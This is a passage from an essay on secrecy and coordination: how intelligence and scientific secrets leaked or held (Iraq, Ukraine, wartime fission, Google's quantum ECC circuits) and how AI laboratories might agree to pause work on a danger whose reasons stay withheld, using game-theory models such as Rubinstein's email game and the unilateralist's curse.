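If four independent sources each multiplied the odds by nine, they would raise a 10% suspicion to 99.9%. One honest source would raise it to 50%, and one liar should leave it at 10%. The analysts had a good reason for hiding their informants' names, but this also made it hard for readers to see how few informants there were. Agencies can limit this problem by giving each informant a permanent code and printing it on every report that relies on that informant. Readers can then see that ten reports share a source without learning who it is.

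The public knew even less. Before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration released a summary of its secret intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The summary left out all the dissents and exaggerated the conclusions, according to Dudding (2021) in the *Yale Law Journal*. Printing the dissents would have endangered few informants, and it would have shown members of Congress that specialists with access to the same secrets disagreed. The bird-flu board later gave its readers this kind of information. Dudding treats the Iraq summary as one of many cases in which presidents released the secrets that suited them. Anyone who receives a partly disclosed warning therefore has reason to ask who chose what to disclose.

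### The warnings about Ukraine

Nineteen years after Powell's speech, the United States again asked other countries to believe secret intelligence about an enemy's plans. From November 2021 it told its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and over the next three months it published much more of the intelligence than governments usually do. In early December officials gave the press satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician it believed Moscow was considering as a puppet leader.

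On 3 February 2022, the State Department announced that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack and use it as an excuse to invade. When Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked for the evidence, the department's spokesman, Ned Price, replied that he had just delivered it, meaning the announcement itself. Lee answered that he remembered the claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

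Anyone could check the part of the warning about troops and tanks near the border, because commercial satellites had photographed them. The dispute was over whether President Putin would use them, and the evidence that he would was mostly secret. Several European governments doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French intelligence services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February and had to leave by road.

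The French had seen the troops too, so more photographs would not have settled the disagreement. They started from a different view of what a sensible Russian leader would do, and Aumann's theorem applies only to people who share the same priors. The French were also largely right about how much Russia would lose by invading. American officials knew a great deal about Russia's plans, but they couldn't learn from those plans how well each side would fight, and they wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. An ally revising its opinion of American intelligence had good reason to trust it more about intentions, but much less reason to trust it about the course of a war.

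Partial disclosure also worked here because the claim was specific and events soon tested it. If Russia had sent its troops home, sceptics would have said the warning was false, the Americans might have replied that publicity had deterred the attack, and outsiders could not have told who was right. The researcher's warning is likely to end in the same kind of argument if the laboratories do as she asks.

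The doubters in Europe did not have to accept the American estimate before taking precautions. In the simplest case, a precaution is worthwhile if

p > C / L

where p is the chance of the disaster, C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it would prevent. Postponing a visit to Kyiv costs so little that a 5% chance of invasion would justify it, whereas imposing heavy sanctions in advance would take a much higher figure. In the same way, A's director might pause one project for a month at 15% but refuse to close the whole line of work at 50%. He should estimate L for himself, since a crank can make any precaution look worthwhile by claiming that the loss would be enormous.

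## How long withheld reasons stay secret

A's director may decide to pause one project for a month and wait for better evidence. Whether that helps depends partly on how long the researcher's secret lasts. If an adversary independently finds the cheap route in the meantime, her silence will only have kept the directors uninformed.

Secrecy slows both sides. An adversary has to find the method for himself, but the people who might build a defence have to work without it too. If silence delays the adversary by x months and the defence by y months, it can help only if

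x > y

Silence may not be enough even if it delays an adversary more than it delays the defence. Suppose that if the reasons were published, the adversary would be ready in six months and the defence in eight. If silence delays the adversary by four months and the defence by one, the defence is ready in nine months, a month before the adversary. If silence delays the adversary by only two months, he is ready in eight months, still a month before the defence.

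Nobody can measure x or y in advance, and x may be negative, because a warning can lead people to look for something they would otherwise have missed. Nuclear fission and Google's quantum circuits are useful cases because the secrets are now public and we can compare what each side knew and when.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In 1935, before anyone knew that uranium could split, Leo Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the participants' papers and on interviews. They thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had patented it.

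News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and if each split released more than one new neutron, those could split further nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. He explained that a chain reaction might make extremely dangerous bombs possible, and said he would cable if his colleagues decided to stop publishing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days later but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

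The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a detailed proposal. Authors would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them yet. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr supported the plan, although Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

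Joliot had several reasons to refuse. He believed in open science. He also expected other groups to publish if his did not, and being beaten to publication would make it harder for him to raise money for nuclear power. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Joliot also expected copies passed around four countries to reach Germany. An American news release, which his group had probably seen, wrongly credited a team in Washington with finding the neutrons first. The group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late".

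He was right that the general idea was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, concludes that it was widely known in 1939 that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. But the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished until Joliot's group estimated it at three to four in *Nature* on 22 April. The estimate was too high, since the true figure is about 2.5, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote separately to their education ministry and war office.

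The French paper hurried the British as well as the Germans, so it is less obvious that the failure of Szilard's appeal was disastrous, as Weart calls it. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, lists British optimism among the reasons Washington expanded its own work in 1941. The Allies' only defence against an atomic bomb was to build one first, so a secret that slowed both sides equally would have gained them nothing.

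### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American journals kept printing fission papers. Szilard asked the U.S. government for help, but it only suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used a committee of the National Research Council to help journal editors decide which papers to withhold. If an editor was unsure about a paper, Breit circulated it to a few colleagues and told the editor whether to print it. He meant to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Weart (1975) records in *Gregory Breit*, an interview with him, that Breit described his subcommittee's field as isotopes because he didn't want to mention uranium.

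The scheme came too late to stop the *Physical Review* from printing a report from Berkeley on 15 June about making neptunium, a new element, from uranium. The Berkeley team hadn't realised that they were describing the first step towards plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton had already sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into another new element that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. The process it predicted became the basis of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

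Withholding Turner's paper was probably the best use of secrecy in the episode, because the paper connected two lines of work that even the Berkeley physicists had not connected. Szilard gained much less by withholding his paper of February 1940, which calculated how a reactor might work. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had already sent his country's army the first half of a report on the same subject in December 1939, and he finished the second half the following February.

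### Fermi's number and the German graphite

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In April 1940 Fermi and his colleague Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found the absorption encouragingly low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but gave way when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

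In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg and got a much higher figure. Germany abandoned graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart thought the course of the Second World War "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi had published.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the measurements and found a less dramatic story. Physicists measure absorption as the size of the target an atom presents to a neutron, in millibarns. The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Fermi's 3.0 was very close, but probably only because of errors in his experiment, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe's figure was 7.5, give or take 1. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so Bothe's figure left hardly any margin.

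Bothe made a mistake, but he also had poor material. German graphite contained much more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than American graphite did. The impurities, measured as the equivalent amount of boron, came to 6.6 parts per million in Bothe's graphite and 1.4 in the graphite the Americans later made for their first reactor. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron by April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was impractical. Petroleum coke was the best raw material, but supplies from America had stopped in 1940, and German steelmakers needed whatever other coke there was. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite before they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

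If Park and colleagues are right, publishing Fermi's number would not have given Germany a reactor. Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 from theory in 1939, so the Germans already had a good figure but lacked good graphite. With a published measurement, Bothe might have realized sooner that his sample was contaminated, which would have saved him perhaps three months. Publication might also have made the army slower to give up, but the army would still have had no clean coke.

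The silence also had a drawback for the Allies. French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and according to Weart, the British followed them in seeing carbon as an unlikely choice. Fermi's result could have changed their minds. So for graphite, x was probably small and y was not zero.

### What the missing papers told Moscow

Secrecy also left a gap in the journals. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. He wanted the Soviet Union to resume nuclear research, which it had suspended in 1941, but he could not persuade his colleagues or officials. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded correctly that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according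 to a New York Review of Books review of a history by David Holloway. Flyorov was in the army at the time, and was recalled from the front in 1943, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Breit's committee was only partly responsible for the gap in the journals. So many American physicists went into war work that the committee eventually received hardly any papers, and the gap would probably have appeared even without censorship. To hide it, someone would have had to keep writing harmless papers.

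It isn't clear that Flyorov's letter made much difference, because Moscow had better information. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), a spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit intelligence reports with changing their view. Some Soviet scientists had seen the military potential of atomic energy without relying on spies or noticing missing papers. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued for military work on it, citing recent research published mostly by foreigners.

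Better security might have prevented the spy's report. But Maslov reached his conclusion on his own from published work, so security in 1941 would not have stopped him. Flyorov inferred the project from the lack of publications, which stricter censorship would only have made more obvious.

The physicists' secrecy probably delayed the spread of the plutonium idea, did little to stop a German graphite reactor, and confirmed to an attentive reader that America was taking the bomb seriously. Nobody can say how long Turner's idea would have stayed hidden. By December 1940 the British physicist John Cockcroft was recommending research on plutonium, but he may not have thought of it independently, because Britain and America had already begun exchanging information.

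### Google's circuits reappear in France

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI announced that it had circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography and offered a zero-knowledge proof instead of the designs. The secret lasted 63 days, by the count in PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), until André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published comparable circuits and the code to build and test them.

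Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google and roughly 10% fewer of the costly Toffoli gates. These are the figures for one point addition, the step that Google's proof covered:

| Version | Google | Schrottenloher |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,192 qubits, 2.4 million Toffoli gates |
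| Fewer gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates | 1,446 qubits, 1.9 million Toffoli gates |

The part of adding two points that uses the most resources is a multiplication that replaces one of its inputs with the product. Earlier designs did this through a division, using a form of Euclid's algorithm that updates two pairs of numbers at every step. Schrottenloher's circuit runs the algorithm on the first pair alone, keeps a compact record of the steps, and then replays them on the second pair. This takes less memory and avoids several multiplications.

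He found the idea in an earlier paper, where it served a different purpose. Craig Gidney, who found Google's improved method, recognised it immediately. Gidney explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Google's team had published the technique four months before the proof, in work on an unrelated quantum algorithm. Many circuits use the same adders and multipliers, so an improvement to one circuit tends to improve the others. To keep the technique secret, the team would have had to hold back the unrelated paper too.

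The announcement also revealed more of the design. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the wording of their proof gave away two of their choices, though earlier work had made both unsurprising. Their paper also set out the attack's overall structure, which Schrottenloher followed. He mainly had to work out the arithmetic, already knowing how well it had to perform.

### Gidney's case for publishing

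Gidney agreed to the proof partly because he liked the idea of publishing one. He didn't expect the secret to last the year, and he later argued that announcing that a secret exists makes it harder to keep, even when the information needed to work it out isn't already public.

The announcement attracts attention, and because quantum computing is a small field, Gidney thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Those people also learn that a solution exists, which Bostrom counted as a hazard in its own right. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. The announcement also reveals who holds the secret. If large quantum computers already existed, an adversary who learned that one team had a much more efficient attack would know whom to threaten. Gidney judged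 the benefits of the proof negligible and concluded that "we should just publish openly."

Two months of secrecy can be long enough if a defence is nearly ready. In 2008, the DNS flaw stayed secret for less than two weeks after the patch came out, and server operators used that time to install it. If, in March, the owners of Bitcoin wallets had been six weeks from finishing their move to safer cryptography, Google's silence could have protected them until they were done. It would hardly have delayed them, since they needed to know how large a quantum computer an attacker would require, and Google published that. When secrecy delays defenders so little, even a short period of it is worth having.

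But the move will take years. Babbush and colleagues pointed out that security researchers often delay publication longer when a flaw is hard to fix, and they considered this flaw hard to fix. A longer delay is reasonable if the secret will last, but this one held for two months, and Google could not extend it.

Withholding the circuit also didn't delay attackers, because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run it. Withholding a design delays an attack only if the design is what the attacker lacks, and here attackers lacked the machine, much as the Germans lacked clean graphite. Gidney put the chance of such a machine being built within years at more than 10% but less than 50%. Even if one is built soon, withholding the design for two months will have made little difference, because others have had it since June.

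### The crowd that came to look

Gidney reported that, as a direct result of Google's paper, somebody was already setting up a public challenge on the same calculation. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition of this kind. Anyone could submit a circuit for adding points on Bitcoin's curve. A program tested each circuit and scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. Contestants worked with AI coding agents and built on each other's entries.

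By 26 July more than a hundred contributors had reduced the best score from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion. Google's figures would have scored about 3 billion. The competition was a little easier than the real attack because it supplied one of the two points as an ordinary number. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to the real attack, its score rose to just under 2 billion, about a third below Google's. They warn that the comparison is rough because different groups count computing resources differently.

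Contestants therefore beat the hidden circuit by a wide margin within four months of the announcement. On these figures, the circuit is no longer worth hiding, and an attacker could use a somewhat smaller or slower machine than he would have needed in March. This suggests that x may have been negative.

It's harder to show that the secrecy attracted the contestants. A claim that thieves might one day redirect a Bitcoin payment in nine minutes would have drawn attention however Google published it, and publishing the circuits would have given contestants a better start. Many of them work for companies that depend on this cryptography and want to know how long it will stay secure. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency, co-wrote both the Google paper and the report on the competition.

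The timing of Schrottenloher's work is slightly better evidence. The key technique had been public for four months before Google's announcement, and nobody else had published a circuit like Google's. Schrottenloher published one two months after the announcement. This is what we would expect if Gidney's argument is right, though a single case could easily be a coincidence.

### Which secrets are short-lived

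Conjecture's formula estimates how likely a secret is to leak from the people who know it. A similar one works for the people who don't. If n capable groups are searching, and each has a probability q of finding the answer in any month, the chance that none of them has found it after t months is

S = (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

If q is 1%, five groups have an even chance of finding it within 14 months, and fifty groups within about six weeks. These figures are only a guide, because real groups differ in ability and learn from each other.

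Published ingredients raise q, because a searcher only has to combine known ideas. Publicity raises n, and so do AI agents, at least where a program can check each attempt, as in ECDSA.Fail. A warning that names its target raises both, because it attracts more searchers and they know where to look. Google's announcement did all of this, whereas Turner's paper stayed unpublished and few people knew there was anything to find.

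The researcher is closer to Google's position. Laboratories A, B and C already work on the ingredients, and they can tell from her letter which line of work worries her. Suppose thirty engineers who hear about the letter start wondering what she has seen, and each has a 1% chance of working it out in any month. Her secret then has an even chance of lasting a little over two months, even if everyone she confided in keeps quiet. She can reduce the risk of a leak by confiding in fewer people, but that won't stop an engineer at B from working out her reasons from the request itself.

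Before she sends the letter, hardly anyone knows there is a secret to look for. If a defence is possible, she would do better to work on that first and write to the laboratories when it is nearly ready. But if one of them is about to find the route anyway, waiting protects nothing and she should write at once.

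## How a group can act together without shared reasons

If the researcher's secret may last only a couple of months, all three laboratories have to act soon. C's director would stop if A and B did, but he won't stop alone. That is reasonable even for someone who believes everything in her letter.

### When stopping pays only if everyone stops

Suppose all three directors believe the warning. Stopping the line of work costs a laboratory 6, in lost products and wasted effort. If all three stop, each also gains 10 from being rid of the danger, and so comes out 4 ahead. If even one carries on, the danger remains and the others have paid 6 for nothing. C's director then faces these payoffs:

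| C's choice | A and B both stop | At least one of them carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | −6 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 |

Everyone stopping is a stable outcome, because no director gains by changing his mind alone. Everyone carrying on is stable for the same reason. If q is the chance that A and B both stop, C's director should stop only if

4q − 6(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 60%. If A and B decide independently, each has to be about 77% likely to stop. With ten rivals instead of two, each would have to be 95% likely. More evidence of the danger won't help him, because he is already convinced. He needs evidence about what A and B will do.

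Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, which is a harsher game. Suppose a laboratory that carries on alone wins customers worth 5. Each laboratory then does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, so all three carry on, although each would prefer that all three stopped.

The withheld reasons may determine whether a laboratory could benefit from continuing while the others stop. It would not benefit if its work alone were enough to cause a disaster that harmed it too, but it might if the disaster required several laboratories pushing each other forward. A director who hasn't seen the reasons can therefore believe the warning completely and still not know whether his rivals will be tempted to cheat.

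### Knowing that the others know

The directors could write to each other and still fail to act together. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that this can happen even when nearly all the messages arrive.

In a simpler case without B, there is a 49% chance that the danger is real, and only A's director learns whether it is. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives this probability to the less likely of its two situations. If the danger is real, his computer automatically sends a message to C. C's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses one message in a hundred, so the exchange eventually stops. Each director sees only how many messages his own computer has sent.

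If C's computer has sent nothing, there is probably no danger, because the alternative is a real danger and a lost first message, which happens less than 0.5% of the time. C's director therefore carries on. Now suppose A's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the network lost the message (a 1% chance), or C's computer received it and the network lost the reply (0.99%). It is slightly more likely than not that C's director doesn't know about the danger and will carry on. A's director would stop only if he were at least 60% sure that C's director would too, so he carries on, although he knows the danger is real. C's director can work out that A's director would carry on in that case. If C's computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more, the most likely explanation is that the confirmation never reached A, so C's director carries on as well. The same reasoning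 applies however many messages the computers have exchanged.

The directors lack common knowledge, which Aumann's theorem also required. A long exchange of messages lets each of them know that the other knows, and know that the other knows this, but every exchange ends after finitely many messages. Rubinstein called his example paradoxical, and most people who had exchanged seventeen confirmations would surely stop. The argument also requires each director to be certain that the other is perfectly rational, that the other is certain of this about him, and so on. Without that assumption, they can coordinate.

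The practical remedy is to have a third party send the message. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If an examiner writes to A and C together and the network loses 1% of messages, a director who gets the letter can be 99% sure that the other got it too, far above the 60% he needs. Both might still carry on as before if each expected the other to ignore the letter, but they could now act together. Telling everyone at once matters because, according to *Faulty Communication*, the original difficulty can persist among several players who meet publicly but never all together. It may therefore not be enough for B's director to see A on Monday and C on Tuesday.

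The directors don't need to know why they are stopping. Only the plan has to be common knowledge, and a closed meeting of three people can make it so without alerting the public. The experts who met on Microsoft's campus in 2008 because of the DNS flaw left knowing who else had agreed to the patch.

### When each director guesses how bad it is

A director who hasn't seen the reasons will make his own estimate of how serious the danger is. Small differences between these estimates can stop people from cooperating even when everybody would gain from it. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme worked this out in 1993, using models they called global games. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later applied these models to currency crises, where speculators profit from attacking a currency only if enough others attack it too.

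Suppose stopping still costs 6, but the benefit if all three stop is some number s, which each director estimates with a small private error. Suppose also that some dangers are so severe that a laboratory would stop alone. Nobody stops when s is below 6, and everybody stops when it is extremely high. A director whose estimate is slightly less extreme thinks the others may have seen extreme ones, so he stops too. The same reasoning then applies to a director with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down. Similar reasoning, starting from the mild cases, leads directors with progressively higher estimates not to stop. Both chains of reasoning end at the same cutoff, and a director stops only if his estimate is above it.

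A director whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff has no idea whether it is the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three. The other two both stop only if his is the lowest, which has a chance of one in three. Stopping is worthwhile for him if

s / 3 > 6

so the cutoff is 18. In the first example s was 10, and all three would carry on, although each would gain 4 if they all stopped. With ten laboratories the cutoff would be 60.

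If an examiner publishes one estimate that all three directors accept, their private guesses no longer matter, and there are again two stable outcomes, one of them good. The estimate need not be very accurate to make the good outcome stable again, which private conviction can't do even when all three directors have it.

### The most confident person decides

The directors discussed so far have believed the warning. Others will not, and the one who believes it least can decide the outcome for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. It shows that even if every member wants only the common good, the group takes the step too often when each acts on his own judgement.

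Suppose five people know the researcher's method and releasing it would be harmful. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If each of ten people independently has a 20% chance of releasing a secret, the chance that at least one does is 89%. Nobody has to be malicious or even unusually careless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the person who values an item most wins it and may well have paid too much. Likewise, the person who releases a secret is whoever most underestimates the harm.

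The same arithmetic applies to stopping. If each director has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing the warning, there is a 64% chance that A and B both believe it, just above the 60% that C's director needs in order to stop. With a fourth laboratory, the chance that the other three all believe it would be 51%, so even a convinced director should carry on.

Bostrom and colleagues argue for a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks. An EA Forum entry on the unilateralist's curse lists ways to do so, such as deliberating before anyone acts, adopting a procedure for group decisions, or deferring to the other members. Only full deliberation requires people to share their reasons, which five people who already hold the secret can do but the three directors cannot.

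Members can vote by giving their opinions without sharing their reasons. If a majority of the five must approve a release, the chance of a wrong release falls from 67% to about 6%. Deferring requires even less information, since a member only needs to know that the others have chosen not to act.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a remedy that works without any communication. Suppose a release is equally likely to be safe or harmful, each person judges correctly 80% of the time, and one of the five judges it safe. On her own evidence she is 80% sure. But her decision makes a difference only if nobody else releases the information. If the other four have looked at it and chosen silence because they judged it harmful, the chance that it is safe is not 80% but

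1 / (1 + 64) ≈ 1.5%

She should hold back. But if all five reason this way, their silence is no longer evidence of what they think, and they may withhold something useful that they all consider safe.

A rule that lets anyone block publication, as Conjecture's does, reverses the curse, because one person's mistake can now suppress a harmless idea. If each of five people independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the idea dangerous, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

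*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often benefited the world, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. This is a good argument against applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for irreversible acts. The EA Forum entry mentions the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which nobody has managed to undo. The historical record also couldn't include a release that ended civilization, because no historians would be left to record it.

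Groups also can't be sure which members would act unilaterally. *My Mental Model of Infohazards* argues that no secret known to two people will last, so anyone who suspects that somebody else knows a dangerous fact should tell the government and then broadcast it. It adds that people with this view won't admit it if they want influence in a community that values secrecy. A group that admits only people who promise discretion may therefore include a few who intend to break that promise on principle.

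### When nobody knows how much is enough

Experiments on climate change show that agreeing to stop something is easier when people know how much they have to stop. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett argued that if countries know exactly where a catastrophe begins, and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, then "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself.

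Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with groups of ten people playing for money. Members could pay towards a common total, and everyone lost a large sum if the total fell short of a threshold. They first proposed a target and pledged amounts, then decided what to pay. Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. For the others, one or both were uncertain.

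Groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided the catastrophe, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When groups were uncertain where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

A simplified example shows why. Ten players each hold tokens worth €1, and each loses €15 unless the group pays in at least 150 tokens. If the others have paid 135, the last player must pay 15. Keeping one of those tokens would save him €1 but lose him €15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Keeping a token then raises the chance of the €15 loss by only one percentage point, which costs him 15 cents on average. Because this is less than the €1 he saves, he keeps the token, and the other players do the same.

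A little uncertainty about the threshold does no harm. If the range is only 10 tokens wide, keeping a token costs a player €1.50 on average, so he contributes it, but at 20 tokens keeping it costs only 75 cents, and he doesn't contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and their players behaved very differently on either side of it. In threshold experiments generally, people who know the threshold pay about what they pledged, while people who don't know it pledge less than they proposed and pay less than they pledged. Groups cope better if some members signal early that they will contribute and everyone shares the burden fairly.

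None of these players was keeping a secret from the others, so applying the results to withheld reasons is an inference. If it holds, the researcher can leave the directors uncertain about how bad the disaster would be, as long as she tells them exactly what they must stop to prevent it. All three laboratories may cooperate if she names two projects to close. If she says only that somewhere between two and forty projects must close, each laboratory may be tempted to close a few and hope that is enough. Unfortunately, the exact list would also show an adversary where to look.

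The comparison flatters her in one respect. The players could see from the rules that the catastrophe was real, and her directors can't.

### Pledges, triggers, votes and payments

Even if the directors know they can't be told the reasons, several arrangements could change the payoffs in the table or the directors' expectations of each other.

The simplest method is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it, which economists call an assurance contract. Each director signs a promise to stop that takes effect once all three have signed. If one refuses, nobody stops and nobody loses anything, so the −6 in the table becomes 0. This works even if a laboratory that carried on alone would win customers worth 5, because its refusal would cancel the agreement and the other laboratories would carry on too. An independent lawyer could hold the signatures and announce them only once all three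 directors have signed, so that a failed attempt wouldn't reveal who took the warning seriously.

Requiring everyone's signature gives each director a veto. If each of the three has a 20% chance of dismissing the warning, the chance that all of them sign is only 51%. Agreement is more likely if the pledge takes effect after two signatures, but the third laboratory can then take customers from the other two, and the pledge is useless if one laboratory is enough to cause the disaster.

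Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. This is weaker than an assurance contract because it depends on others slowing down, not just promising to. Two companies could sincerely make this statement and still carry on indefinitely, each waiting for the other to slow down first.

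A joint pledge to stop selling or developing something may also break antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) addresses this fear inside AI companies. One remedy set out in Lawfare is for American authorities to declare that they will judge good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as illegal in itself. That would help companies whose reasons are public. But if three laboratories stopped a profitable line of work and refused to explain why, they would look like a cartel, and a court weighing the benefits would need some way to hear their reasons in private.

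The laboratories could instead agree on a trigger before anyone has a warning to give. They would choose an examiner and a list of precautions, and promise to take any precaution on the list when the examiner calls for it. Because the examiner tells everyone at once, the announcement solves the problem in Rubinstein's game. Signing before they know whom the precautions will burden also helps, since C's director can't object that the rule is aimed at him. But the list has to include the right precaution, which is hard to specify for a danger nobody has discovered yet. A sceptical director will also want a limit on what the examiner can demand.

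A cleared group could decide by vote. Each laboratory would send one trusted person to read the researcher's method, and the directors would promise beforehand to follow the majority. A director who distrusts the researcher may well trust his own employee. The group could publish the count, as the bird-flu board did, to show how divided it was. But voting only removes independent mistakes, so it won't help if all the members misread the method in the same way. The members would also return to laboratories that could profit from what they had read.

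Money can sometimes replace trust. Suppose a fund promises 7 to any laboratory that stops while another carries on. With that promise, stopping brings 4 if the others stop and 1 if they don't, so every director who believes the warning stops, and the fund pays nothing. If carrying on alone wins customers worth 5, the promise isn't enough, and the fund has to pay each laboratory more than 1 to stop. A director who thinks the danger is imaginary sees no benefit in anyone stopping and will want more than 6.

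Compensation is the only one of these arrangements that works on someone who rejects the warning completely. But it gives laboratories a reason to start alarming projects so that somebody will pay them to stop, and an adversary can infer from a large payment that the project matters.

### The companies' proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint request for the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said he signed because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", a reason C's director would recognise (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

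Most of the evidence behind this debate, including the attack on Hugging Face, is public, so the debate tests whether people can cooperate when they disagree about their reasons more than whether they can cooperate despite secrets. The statement did well on the first test. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Anyone at one company can now look up who has signed at the others, and knows that people there can do the same.

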